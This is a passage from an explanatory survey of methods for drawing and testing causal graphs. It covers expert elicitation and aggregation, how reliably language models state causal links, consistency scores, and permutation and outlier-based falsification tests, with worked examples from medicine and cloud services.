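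Their example is a hypothetical study of whether parents' past drinking leads adolescents to drink. The study controls for the adolescent's sex and use of other drugs, so both start as confounders in the graph. But an adolescent's drug use can't have caused the parents' earlier drinking, so the arrow from drug use to parents' drinking has to be reversed. This makes drug use a mediator, and controlling for it would hide part of the effect. The parents' drinking and the adolescent's sex don't affect each other, so controlling for sex removes no bias but may make the estimate more precise.

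Reviewers start with every possible arrow, so they must justify each one they delete. This does not help with causes that no study measured. After adding a second study, Ferguson and colleagues get a graph with no confounders among the recorded variables, yet parents also pass on genes that affect drinking. Reviewers are supposed to add important variables that the studies missed, so the method still relies on the reviewers' own knowledge.

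It is also a lot of work. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* warns that it quickly becomes infeasible when many studies exist, and that their authors may have chosen controls without thinking about causes. The paper recommends a shorter search for common causes, followed by a discussion with experts. In *Constructing Directed Acyclic Graphs (DAGs) to Inform Tobacco Cessation Intervention Research*, two reviewers independently collected arrows from studies that had found statistically significant links. Working independently is a good safeguard, but requiring statistical significance can leave out a real effect that a study was too small to detect.

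*Reflection on modern methods* describes a procedure in which experts draft their own graph before commenting on those the researchers have drawn from the literature. This should make the experts less likely to copy the researchers' mistakes. The procedure produces a set of graphs, and the researchers use the whole set to work out what to adjust for. *Building causal models in pain research* follows similar steps with three sources (published studies, researchers and people who live with chronic pain) but merges the results into one final graph. A single graph is easier to use, but a set shows the reader what people disagreed about.

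### Combining many people's answers

The simplest way to combine experts' answers without a discussion is to vote on each arrow. If 11 experts each have a 70% chance of being right about an arrow and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If all 11 learned the answer from the same textbook, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and asking more people who read that textbook won't help.

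Voting can also create a loop that is in none of the doctors' graphs. Suppose one doctor thinks that poor sleep causes pain, which causes low mood. A second thinks that pain causes low mood, which causes poor sleep. A third thinks that low mood causes poor sleep, which causes pain. The arrows from sleep to pain, pain to mood and mood to sleep each get two of the three votes, and together they form a loop.

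Lin and colleagues distinguish two better approaches. The first works out a graph for each person and then combines the graphs, giving more weight to reliable people. The second treats each answer as evidence about one shared graph, allowing for each person's reliability and each question's difficulty. It takes more computation but makes better use of people who know only part of the subject, such as a lung specialist who knows nothing about the risks of travel.

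Lin and colleagues asked 20 people about pairs of variables in the lung disease model and found that the strength of the answers varied widely between people and between questions. Their evidence that weighting helps comes from a simulation in which one good, three moderate and one poor expert compared pairs of variables from a 37-variable medical network. Giving more weight to the more accurate experts recovered the true causal order more clearly than a plain average did. In a real project, nobody knows in advance who is accurate. They suggest looking for people who contradict themselves, but someone who is consistently wrong would pass this check. They also suggest checking answers with language models, although these may share popular misconceptions.

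Treating even a trusted expert's answer as certain is risky. *From Guess2Graph* (2025) gives an example in which an expert wrongly rules out any link between one variable and the others. The PC algorithm then never checks whether holding that variable fixed would make the others unrelated, so it keeps three false links even with unlimited data. The paper's solution is to let experts influence only the order of the tests.

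### Does the disagreement matter?

Two experts can disagree about an arrow in a causal graph and still agree on how to estimate an effect. We can check whether they do by deriving the estimate from each expert's graph and comparing the two.

A simplified model of how the virus reaches the air sacs has three variables and no other common causes. Both experts think that a throat infection puts virus into the blood, which carries it to the air sacs. The first expert also draws an arrow directly from throat infection to air-sac infection. To estimate how much a throat infection raises the risk of air-sac infection, both experts can compare patients with and without a throat infection. They can do this without resolving their disagreement or adjusting for other variables, because nothing points into throat infection in either graph, so there is no back-door path.

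Suppose we want to know the effect of acidosis on the risk of death, and two doctors draw the arrow between acidosis and lung damage in opposite directions. Both agree that either condition can lead to death. The numbers below are invented.

| | With acidosis | Of whom die | Without acidosis | Of whom die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung damage | 400 | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| No lung damage | 100 | 15 | 400 | 20 |
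| All | 500 | 135 | 500 | 40 |

If lung damage causes acidosis, lung damage is a confounder and we have to adjust for it. Acidosis raises the death rate from 20% to 30% among patients with lung damage and from 5% to 15% among the others, so its effect is 10 percentage points. If acidosis instead causes lung damage, lung damage is a mediator and we should not adjust for it. The effect is then the difference between the overall death rates with acidosis (27%) and without it (8%), which is 19 points, nearly twice the effect when the arrow points the other way.

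Li and Kilbertus (2025), in *Graph Distance Based on Cause-Effect Estimands with Latents*, turn this comparison into a measure of how far apart two graphs are, which also works when some confounders are hidden. For each pair of variables, their program lists the valid formulas for the effect of one on the other under each graph. It then calculates

1 − (number of formulas that both graphs support) / (number that the second graph supports),

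with separate rules for effects that a graph rules out or that no formula can identify. The distance is the average over all pairs, from 0 for complete agreement to 1.

In tests on random graphs with five variables, making one change at a time, reversing an arrow produced an average distance of 0.34, compared with 0.14 for adding an arrow and 0.13 for deleting one. The most common older measure counts the differences between two graphs, so it would give all three changes the same score. If the result carries over to real graphs, people running a workshop should spend more time on the directions of arrows than on whether to include a doubtful one. But these are averages, and a single missing arrow from a confounder can still make an estimate badly wrong.

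The distance also depends on which formulas we compare. Suppose we want to know what would happen if a drug cleared the virus from the blood. Under the first expert's graph, throat infection is a confounder, so we must adjust for it. Under the second expert's graph we don't need to, but the adjusted formula still gives the right answer. Li and Kilbertus discuss a pair of graphs like this. Their measure counts a disagreement, because the second graph also supports a shorter formula that is wrong if the first graph is right. An older measure counts none, because it always adjusts for the direct causes of the treatment. For someone who has to produce an estimate, the older measure is more useful here, because adjusting for throat infection works whichever expert is right.

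The program becomes impractical for large graphs because the computation grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. It also compares formulas, not their results, so it can't tell whether two formulas give 10 and 19 points or 10 and 11. A hospital that cares about only two or three effects can derive the formulas by hand and calculate both answers from its own data.

If the records show only whether a patient ever had lung damage, no single adjustment for acidosis works under both graphs. If they also show when the damage occurred, the hospital can adjust for damage that came before the acidosis and leave out damage that came after it. Both doctors may be right, since the two arrows could describe different days of the same illness.

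## Language models as a source of causal claims

Doctors spent many hours drawing the COVID-19 graphs, but language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can answer questions about causes in seconds. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that these models are good at identifying which of two variables affects the other, even when they see only the variables' names. This could be very useful because data often can't show which way an arrow should point.

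Researchers have mostly tested language models on well-known causal graphs that have been public for decades. A model's training text may have included these graphs, so the model may just be reproducing them. If so, a high score would be weak evidence that the model would do well on a new subject.

### Reciting a textbook graph

*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* reports a simple check from January 2026 in which gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, had to list the arrows of five published networks from the networks' names. Its answer for Asia, the textbook model of lung disease that Lin and colleagues also used, was almost perfect. It left out only a variable that records whether a patient has either tuberculosis or lung cancer, and drew arrows from each of these diseases straight to their effects.

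The model showed little or no sign of having memorized the other four networks. Its network for football betting shared two arrows with the real one, and its network for property investment shared none. For the respiratory disease network, only 5 of the 20 variables matched. For Alarm, a 37-variable network for monitoring patients, the model returned an empty list.

Other models may have memorized more. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on models such as GPT-4. From the name "Alarm" alone, the model listed all the network's variables, which it could hardly have worked out by reasoning. It also produced every arrow in Asia when given that network's variables, but this is weaker evidence of memorization because anyone who knows that smoking causes lung cancer could get some of those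 arrows right.

Srivastava and colleagues took four graphs from studies published after the model's training data ended, so that it could not have memorised them. Two of these are the graphs that Mascaro and colleagues' doctors drew. They scored each answer by its F1, which combines precision (the share of claimed arrows that are right) and recall (the share of true arrows found) and runs from 0 to 1. A method that builds the graph step by step from a language model's answers scored 0.93 on Asia. It scored at most 0.60 on the new graphs, and 0.05 on the larger COVID-19 graph, which has 63 variables.

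Memorisation probably explains part of this drop, but the new graphs are also harder. One of them, about Alzheimer's disease, includes every arrow that at least two of five experts agreed on, and those experts disagreed a lot. GPT-4-Turbo, which came out after these graphs were published, scored about the same as earlier models. A graph that appears in only a few documents may be too rare to memorise.

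### Plausible links and direct links

The largest of these tests is in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, August 2026), which asked 12 language models about every ordered pair of variables in each of six published graphs, and whether the first variable directly causes the second. With five versions of the prompt, this came to about 2.5 million questions. The models have openly available weights, come from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, and range from 4 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows average results for the seven smaller models (up to 14 billion parameters) and the five larger ones (31 billion or more).

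| Graph | Precision, smaller models | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia, 7-variable version | 41.5% | 60.8% | 83.0% |
| COVID | 26.1% | 41.2% | 54.5% |
| River status | 19.8% | 21.6% | 59.7% |
| Hepar2 (liver disease) | 6.2% | 8.6% | 59.3% |
| Coal gasifier | 4.9% | 6.9% | 50.5% |
| Munin1 (nerves and muscles) | 1.8% | 1.8% | 48.0% |

The larger models found about half or more of the true arrows in every graph, but they also produced many false ones. Asia is the only graph for which most of the arrows they produced were correct, and a separate check suggested that five of the 12 models had learned that graph in training.

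Precision is so low partly because most pairs of variables have no arrow between them. In a graph with 100 variables and 150 arrows, 9,750 of the 9,900 ordered pairs have no arrow. A model that finds half of the true arrows and wrongly predicts an arrow for 28% of the other pairs would predict 75 true arrows and 2,730 false ones. Its precision would be under 3%, although it would classify 72% of the pairs correctly.

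Kumar and colleagues also looked at which pairs the models got wrong. The models claimed a direct link for 40.0% of the pairs where A affects B only through other variables, 36.0% of the pairs where the arrow runs from B to A, and 28.2% of all remaining pairs without an arrow. Kumar and colleagues conclude that language models often recognise that two things are causally related but not how. The rates support this, but confusion between direct and indirect links can't explain all the errors. About nine in ten of the false arrows are among the remaining pairs, because there are so many of them. Some of these pairs are related in other ways, for example through a common cause.

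A plausible causal link can turn out to be indirect. In an example from the paper, exposure to a virus causes infection, which causes a positive test. Most people would agree that exposure causes positive tests, but whether it does so *directly* depends on whether infection is one of the variables in the graph, so nobody can tell from the names of the other two variables alone. Similarly, the arrow that gpt-5-nano drew from tuberculosis to X-ray results is right in a version of Asia without the "either disease" variable and wrong in the full version. Its answer is almost perfect, but only four of its eight arrows are right if we score it by counting matching arrows.

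The same model did better when it didn't have to judge directness. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging*, several algorithms first proposed links from data, and the researchers then asked gpt-5-nano about the doubtful ones. Averaged over five networks, it answered 93.3% of questions about direction correctly, but only 66.4% of questions about whether two variables had any causal link, direct or indirect. On the property network, the second figure was 43.9%, which is worse than chance. Some of these mistakes may come from flaws in the networks. In Alarm, a kinked breathing tube has no effect on whether blood passes through the lungs without picking up oxygen, although a doctor might well expect one. The figures for direction may also be slightly inflated, because the prompts for Alarm included hints, such as that measurements can't cause the physical states they measure.

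A graph with too many arrows can badly distort an estimate, even though it may seem cautious, because some of the extra arrows point the wrong way, as in the example of acidosis and lung damage.

Kumar and colleagues tried to reduce the false arrows by asking one question for each pair, with three answers to choose from: A causes B, B causes A, or neither directly causes the other. This did not reliably help. With the original yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.3-70B found only 8% of the true arrows, on average over four graphs. With three options it found 80%, but on Munin1 it also drew arrows for 91% of the pairs that should have had none.

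### When the models were confident

The models usually gave high confidence scores to their false arrows, which makes those arrows more harmful. The score was at least 80 out of 100 for 81% of the false arrows between indirectly linked variables and for 85% of the reversed arrows.

Kumar and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative. The models' stated confidence scored 0.45 for the larger models and 0.36 for the smaller ones, so they tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

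Agreement was a better guide: for the larger models, the share of the five prompts that led to the same answer had an AUROC of 0.77. Kumar and colleagues caution that agreement's advantage over the other measures was not statistically significant, but with only six graphs, their test could not have found a significant difference. The smallest p-value it can produce is 2/2⁶, or about 0.031. Correcting for six comparisons multiplies this by six to give 0.1875, which is the smallest corrected value they report.

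Arrows are often wrong even when most prompts agree on them. Keeping only the arrows that at least four of the five prompts supported removed 45% of the arrows from the larger models' graphs and raised precision from 25% to 33%, so two out of three remaining arrows were still wrong.

These results cover only six graphs from a collection of 35, and Kumar and colleagues treat each published graph as the truth, although its creators had to decide which links to include. The models were given no data and are far less capable than the best models of late 2026. It is hard to guess from the table how those would do, because the larger models did much better than the smaller ones on Asia and COVID, a little better on three other graphs and no better on Munin1, whose 186 variables have code-like names.

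### Checking claims against each other

Jahn and Janzing (2026), in *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility*, propose a check that, unlike all these tests, needs no reference graph. It takes a claim about every pair of variables and tests whether the claims are compatible with each other, given the correlations in the data. Each claim consists of a direction and a total effect, direct and indirect combined. The total effect is the number of standard deviations by which the second variable would change if an intervention raised the first by one standard deviation.

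One example has three variables, which we can call schooling, income and happiness, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. Suppose a language model's output includes the claims that schooling affects both income and happiness, and that income affects happiness, with an effect of 0.5 in each case.

Each claim looks fine alone, because an effect of 0.5 fully explains a correlation of 0.5 without a hidden common cause. To see what the claims imply together, we first work out the direct effect of schooling on happiness. Schooling raises happiness by 0.5 in total, of which 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 goes through income, so the direct effect must be the other 0.25.

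Schooling is then a common cause of income and happiness, which adds 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 to their correlation. The claimed effect of income, 0.5, brings the total to 0.625. But the correlation in the data is only 0.5, so some hidden influence must contribute −0.125. It would have to push income and happiness in opposite directions and exactly cancel schooling's contribution.

Jahn and Janzing turn this into a score. For each pair, they calculate

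(correlation left unexplained by the pair's own claim)² − (correlation left unexplained by all the claims together)²

and add up the results. Here the first term is zero for all three pairs, and the second is zero except for income and happiness. The score is 0 − (−0.125)² ≈ −0.016, and a negative score counts against the claims.

The score is based on the assumption that a model of all the variables together should not need more hidden confounding than the same variables considered two at a time. Jahn and Janzing call this the confounding postulate. For example, schooling is a hidden common cause when we look only at income and happiness, but it is no longer hidden once we add it to the model, so there should be less hidden confounding left.

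It is usually reasonable to expect true claims to have a positive score, but they can have a negative one. For example, long working hours might raise income and make people less happy. If this contributed −0.125 to the correlation, all three claims would be true and the score would still be −0.016. Jahn and Janzing prove that true claims have a positive score on average if causal effects average zero and are drawn at random, independently of one another and of the hidden confounding. In their simulations, most sets of true claims had positive scores, and this share fell as they added errors.

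A positive score is inconclusive, because false claims can also fit together. Suppose we lower the claimed effect of income on happiness to one third. The direct effect of schooling on happiness is then 0.5 − 0.5 × ⅓ = ⅓, and schooling adds 0.5 × ⅓ = ⅙ to the correlation between income and happiness. Since ⅓ + ⅙ = 0.5, no hidden influence is needed. On its own, the claim about income and happiness leaves ⅙ unexplained, so the score is (⅙)² ≈ +0.028. But all the correlations are equal, so we would get the same score if we swapped schooling and happiness throughout. The claims would then be that happiness affects income and schooling, and that income affects schooling. These contradict the original claims, so at least one of the two sets must be false.

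### What language models claimed about countries

Jahn and Janzing applied the score to ten language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3, using data on 179 countries. The seven variables were population density, literacy, income, access to sanitation, smoking, happiness and life expectancy. Each model received descriptions of the variables and all the correlations, put the variables in causal order, and then estimated the effect for each of the 21 pairs. The researchers repeated this 15 times for each model.

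More capable models tended to score higher, but many of the ten language models failed the check by scoring below zero. Effects drawn at random passed with a score above zero, so passing is weak evidence for a model's causal claims.

The models may have failed because they relied too heavily on the correlations in the prompt. If a model gives each pair's correlation as its effect, the first term of the score is zero for every pair, so the score can't be positive. In the countries data, population density has a correlation of 0.708 with income and 0.078 with happiness, while income and happiness have a correlation of 0.745. Suppose a model copied these three numbers as the effects of density on income, density on happiness and income on happiness. Density would then raise happiness by 0.708 × 0.745 ≈ 0.53 through income, and would have to lower it directly by about 0.45 for the total effect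 to be 0.078. The score for these three variables alone would be about −0.10. Jahn and Janzing don't report whether any model did this.

They also have a version for claims that state only whether an effect or a hidden common cause exists. For example, if A affects B and B affects C, then A should also affect C, unless the effects cancel. This version counts roughly how many claims would have to change to make them all consistent. Some models did well by claiming that almost all the variables were connected to each other, which is hard to contradict but not very informative. Among the graphs with fewer connections, the best came from a Claude Opus model and needed four changes. A related method tests discovery algorithms by comparing their results on different subsets of the variables.

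These checks work best for rejecting a set of claims or comparing several sets, and they don't show which of the 21 claims is false.

### Combining claims with data

Besides checking a language model's claims against data, researchers can give both to a discovery algorithm. Srivastava and colleagues run the PC algorithm but forbid it to remove any link that the language model proposed, and they use the model's directions first. The table shows each method's F1 on their four recent graphs, with the better of two versions for methods that use PC.

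| Graph | Language model | PC algorithm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Swedish bus delays | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19 complications | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The combination performed best of the three on every graph, but still very poorly on the largest. Srivastava and colleagues generated the COVID-19 data from the doctors' graphs, so a high score there means that the method recovered what the doctors believed, which may differ from how the disease works.

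Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, give the language model's answers less influence. They ask it the same question five times and keep only the directions it gives every time. These directions can orient a link that remains after tests on the data, but they can't add one. This fits the evidence that language models are more accurate about the direction of a link than about whether it exists.

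To limit memorisation, Li and Russo generate random graphs and then look for real concepts that fit them in CauseNet, a large collection of causal statements from the web. A model may know each statement, but it is unlikely to have seen the whole graph. With claims from Google's gemini-2.5-flash, the F1 of their method rose from 0.67 to 0.81 on graphs with five variables, but only from 0.63 to 0.65 on graphs with 15. The gains may be smaller in practice, because another language model wrote the variable descriptions after seeing the true graph. When the claims were poor and the evidence from the data was good, adding the claims lowered the F1 by 0.12 on average. Li and Russo's program treats a unanimous direction as a fact and discards test results that conflict with it.

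### Free-text answers

Many people will skip the graph and ask a chatbot their what-if question directly. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) test such answers in *The Illusion of What If*, using 220 open questions about science, history and society. There is no ground truth for a question such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted, so they score the explanation instead of the conclusion.

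Another language model, GPT-5.4, breaks each answer into a graph of causal steps. Half of the score is the share of these steps that the text clearly states and supports. The other half comes from a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the premise, covering the main mechanisms and acknowledging uncertainty. The table shows the scores out of 100.

| Model | Causal steps | Requirements | Final score |
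|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 |

These models are much stronger than most models in the tests of causal graphs, but their answers often had gaps. Among answers that scored below 60, every model's most common fault was a missing or unsupported causal step. Some of these answers also drifted from the premise, including 14.5% of GPT-5.5's and at least 30% of every other model's. The automatic scores agreed fairly well with human scores (a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between humans).

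Wang and colleagues stress that the score measures how coherent and complete an explanation is, not whether it is true. An answer that spelled out every step of a false mechanism could score well on both halves of the score, so checking whether the steps are true would still require evidence about the world. The first half is also a proportion, so an answer with one well-supported step can get full marks for it, while a longer answer risks losing some.

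## Testing a cloud system's causal graph against its data

Engineers who run a cloud system can get a causal graph from monitoring software that records which programs call which. An online shop, for example, may consist of dozens of small programs, or services, that send each other requests. When a customer opens a page, the website might call a search service, which calls a database. The website has to wait for the search service, and the search service for the database, so delays and errors travel in the opposite direction to the calls. If the engineers draw each call as an arrow and then reverse every arrow, they get a causal graph: database → search → website.

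This graph may be wrong. Two services may slow down together because they share a machine, which the call graph doesn't show. Too many requests from the website can also overload the database, so some effects may run in the same direction as the calls. Nobody has the true graph, but the engineers have records of the delays. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* to introduce a way to test a graph against such records.

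### Counting violations

A causal graph implies that some variables are independent, and data can contradict this. Once we hold a variable's direct causes fixed, it should be unrelated to the other variables it does not affect, and the graph's remaining independences follow from these. The chain from database through search service to website implies only that the database and website delays are unrelated at times when the search service is equally slow. As a simple test, we can predict each of these two delays from the search delay with a straight line and check whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. If they are, the graph probably lacks an arrow or a common cause. The R package dagitty, which Textor, van der Zander and Ankan document in *Graphical Analysis of Structural Causal Models*, lists the independences that a graph implies, and researchers in many fields use it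 to run such tests.

The results can be hard to interpret because a very weak correlation can be statistically significant in a large sample. *Bidirectional Associations Between Blood Glucose and Blood Pressure* tested 51 implied independences, and 46 failed. One failure was a partial correlation of −0.041 between blood pressure and waist size (p < .001). A correlation that small explains less than 0.2% of the variation and reaches that p-value only with more than about 6,000 people. *Too threatened to try*, which examines why scientists neglect some species of rays and skates, counted a violation only if it was statistically significant and explained more than 5% of the variation. All 35 independences in its graph passed. The independence between blood pressure and waist size would also have passed under this rule.

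The number of violations also depends on the test and on the shape of the graph. At the 5% level, about one in 20 true independences should fail by chance. But no general-purpose test keeps to that rate for every kind of data. In simulations by Eulig and colleagues, up to 20% of a correct graph's independences failed even after a correction for multiple testing. A graph with few arrows also implies more independences than one with many, so it has more chances to fail.

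Researchers sometimes use the violations to repair a graph. In *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*, the researchers drew a graph from the literature, tested it with dagitty and then added 13 arrows, guided by the results and their own expertise. This is sensible, but each added arrow removes at least one implied independence, so the repaired graph faces fewer tests on the same data, whether or not the new arrows are real. Testing the repaired graph on new data would be fairer.

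### Shuffling the labels

Eulig and colleagues compare the number of violations with the number expected from a graph unrelated to the data. They keep the arrows where they are and assign the variables' names to the positions at random. Each shuffled graph implies as many independences as the original, and testing them requires holding the same numbers of variables fixed, so the tests should make errors at a similar rate. If the engineers' graph reflects how the system works, it should have fewer violations than almost all the shuffled ones.

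The method uses two p-values:

E = share of shuffled graphs that are Markov equivalent to the original,

V = share of shuffled graphs with no more violations than the original.

E depends only on the graph, and V also depends on the data. At the 5% level, there are three possible verdicts:

- If E is above 5%, the graph is not falsifiable by this test.
- If E is at most 5% and V is above 5%, the graph is falsified.
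- If both are at most 5%, the graph is not falsified.

The chain of three services shows why E is necessary. There are six ways to assign three names to the chain.

| Service in the middle | Labellings | Implied independence |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 | Database and website, given search |
| Database | 2 | Search and website, given database |
| Website | 2 | Database and search, given website |

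Two of the six labellings, the engineers' graph itself and its exact reverse, imply the same independence as that graph. E is therefore 2/6, or 1/3, so the test can't falsify the graph at the 5% level. V can't be below 1/3 either, because the reversed chain always has the same number of violations. If the method used only V, it would falsify the chain even when the chain was right. The test can't falsify any three-variable graph at the 5% level, because the original is always one of the six labellings and E is therefore at least 1/6. For a chain of four variables, E is 2/24, or about 8%, so a chain needs at least five variables (2/120, or 1.7%) before this test can falsify it.

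The second verdict, "falsified", means only that the graph did not do significantly better than chance. A correct graph can also receive it when there is too little data. In Eulig and colleagues' simulations, the average V for correct graphs stayed below 5% except with small graphs and only ten observations.

The number of shuffles matters too. The DoWhy library includes the test and demonstrates it in *Falsification of User-Given Directed Acyclic Graphs* on a simulated system of five variables. An imaginary expert's graph has one false arrow and lacks one true arrow, and the data violate 2 of the 11 independences it implies. One run with 20 shuffles gives a V of 0.15 and rejects the graph, but another run with the same graph and data gives a V of 0 and does not reject it. Five variables have only 120 labellings, so the program could have tried them all.

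The demonstration also departs from the published rule. The correct graph has no violations, but 2 of the 20 shuffled graphs have none either, so V is 0.10 and the correct graph should count as falsified. DoWhy does not reject it, presumably because it has no violations.

### Results for the cloud graph

To test the reversed call graph, Eulig and colleagues ran a demonstration pet-adoption website on Amazon's cloud for six days and averaged each service's delays over 20-minute periods. They also tested two widely accepted graphs, one of signalling proteins in immune cells and one of what determines a car's fuel consumption.

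| Graph | Variables | Arrows | Observations | Independences violated | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | 11 | 19 | 853 | 8% | 0.03 |
| Cars | 6 | 9 | 398 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Cloud services | 39 | 40 | 432 | 22% | 0.00 |

All three graphs did better than chance, although each had more violations than the 5% that a naive reading would allow. In DoWhy's demonstration, a protein graph violates 21 of 49 independences and still does better than 99% of its shuffled versions. The share of violations is probably higher there because the dataset is larger, which makes smaller correlations significant.

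These results don't establish that the cloud graph is correct. The violations could be false alarms, or the graph could be partly wrong and have passed the test anyway. Eulig and colleagues treat the graph as a working hypothesis.

They also used simulated experts to measure how wrong a graph has to be before it fails. One kind knows every arrow among some of the variables and guesses the rest. The other starts with the true graph and adds, removes and reverses arrows. On simulated systems with 10 to 30 variables, the true graph beat chance at the 1% level in every setting. Graphs typically failed to beat chance at that level if the expert knew at most 60% of the variables, or made at least 1.5 errors for every true arrow. On the three real datasets, graphs typically failed at the 5% level if the expert knew at most 80% of the variables or made at least one error for every two arrows. These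 thresholds are based on the average V of 50 graphs, so they don't measure the share of individual graphs that would fail.

Eulig and colleagues conclude that "better than random" is a surprisingly high bar. This is fair for experts who guess much of the graph. But the protein graph has 19 arrows, so one error for every two arrows means nine or ten errors, and a graph with fewer errors than that could often pass the test. An engineer estimating the effect of one service on another may need every arrow near those two services to be right.

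### How stable are discovered graphs?

Eulig and colleagues tried three discovery algorithms on the protein data, and the graphs from two of them did not do significantly better than chance. The test is also harder to interpret for graphs learned from data, because an algorithm that builds a graph from the independences in a dataset will produce one that matches them. Only independences that the algorithm did not use can be evidence for the graph.

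Another way to check an algorithm is to see whether its graph changes when the data change slightly. *Shaky Structures* (Hulse, Eisty and Menzies, 2025) tested four discovery algorithms on 23 datasets about software projects. In the graph for version 1.5 of a program called Ant, bugs affect the number of methods that a piece of code uses, which in turn affects the number of lines of code. In the graph for version 1.7, lines of code affect bugs. Someone who trusted the later graph might shorten the code to reduce bugs, but according to the earlier graph, this would not work.

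Hulse and colleagues measure the overlap between two graphs by dividing the number of arrows in both by the number in either. The table shows the average overlap for the datasets about bugs.

| Graphs compared | PC | FCI | GES | LiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 90% samples of the same data | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Successive releases of a project | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Different projects | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

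The graphs that two different algorithms produced from the same dataset had a median overlap of only 0.25. If two graphs have 20 arrows each and share eight, their overlap is 8/32 = 0.25, and each graph misses 60% of the other's arrows. Hulse and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they take the 0.25 to mean that one algorithm usually misses three-quarters of the arrows that another finds. By the same calculation, an overlap of 0.52 means that each graph misses about a third of the other's arrows, which is still a lot when the only difference is which tenth of the data was left out.

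The graph also depends on the significance level that the user chooses for the independence tests in PC and FCI. Hulse and colleagues tried levels from 0.001 to 0.999. Nobody would use most of these, but on many datasets the graph changed sharply even between 0.025 and 0.075.

Some of this instability probably comes from the data, since most of these datasets have only a few hundred rows and several of their 20 or so features measure the size of a piece of code in different ways. The differences between releases and projects may also be partly real. But the results for random samples are a good reason to rerun an algorithm many times before relying on any one arrow. An arrow that appears every time may still be wrong, because an unrecorded common cause affects every sample in the same way.

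### Contradictions between overlapping sets of variables

*Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2024) varies the columns of the data instead of the rows. It runs a discovery algorithm on several overlapping sets of variables and checks whether the resulting graphs contradict each other. They should not if the algorithm's assumptions hold and there is enough data. This is similar to checking whether a language model's claims about pairs of variables are consistent with each other.

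One of their examples has a structure that could occur in the cloud system. Suppose the website waits for the search service, which waits for the database. When the database is slow, the website also switches to a simpler page that loads faster, which exactly makes up for the slower search. The delays of the database and the website are then unrelated, which violates faithfulness.

We run the PC algorithm on search, payment and website. Search and payment are unrelated, but both are related to the website, so the algorithm makes the website a collider and draws an arrow from search to website. Then we run it on database, search and website. The database and the website are unrelated, but both are related to search, so the algorithm makes search the collider and draws an arrow from website to search. Each graph looks fine alone, but they can't both be right. Collecting more data wouldn't remove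 the contradiction, because the two effects cancel in the system itself.

Faller and colleagues turn this idea into two scores. For the graphical score, they start with the graph of all the variables and derive the graph it implies for each smaller set, for example by replacing a path through an omitted variable with a direct arrow. They then count the differences between each implied graph and the one the algorithm finds for that set, and average the counts. The interventional score is based on the pairs of variables for which the algorithm's results could conflict about the effect of one variable on the other. It is the share of those pairs for which the graphs do conflict.

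The researchers tested the interventional score on 100 simulated datasets that met the assumptions of the RCD algorithm. Even then, the graphs often contradicted each other. Datasets with more contradictions also tended to have more errors in the full graph, with a correlation of 0.52 after allowing for the number of arrows. This correlation is useful but leaves about three-quarters of the variation in errors unexplained. The researchers also used the score to choose between two settings of the algorithm, and picked the better one for 68% of the datasets and the worse one for 28%.

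A bad score is evidence that the algorithm is unreliable on that dataset, not that a particular graph is wrong. The algorithm may get the graph of all the variables right and still make a mistake on a smaller set. Faller and colleagues argue that we still shouldn't trust the full graph in that case, because the algorithm would have found it by luck. An engineer can't use this check on a hand-drawn graph, because there is no algorithm to rerun.

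An algorithm can also get a perfect score while producing useless graphs. Faller and colleagues describe one that ranks the variables by how unpredictable they are, draws arrows from each variable to all those after it, and adds a possible hidden common cause for every pair. Its graphs never contradict each other, but nobody could use them to estimate any effect. The researchers also give no threshold for a good enough score.

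### What a single outage can reveal

Independence tests can't distinguish the chain from database to website from its reverse, but an outage sometimes can. In July 2026, Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, published tests based on the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. They give each value the score

S = −log(probability of a value at least this extreme),

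using the natural logarithm, so a one-in-a-thousand delay has a score of 6.9. If a graph has an arrow from a service with a low score to one with a much higher score, and nothing went wrong in the second service itself, the graph is suspect.

Suppose the database breaks down and we know it is the root cause, meaning the fault began there. The table below uses invented numbers. A service's "jump" is the amount by which its score exceeds that of its direct cause in the graph, or its whole score if it has no cause in the graph. We leave out the root cause because its fault explains its own score.

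| Service | Probability of such a delay | Score | Jump, database → search → website | Jump, website → search → database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | – | – |
| Search | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Website | 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |

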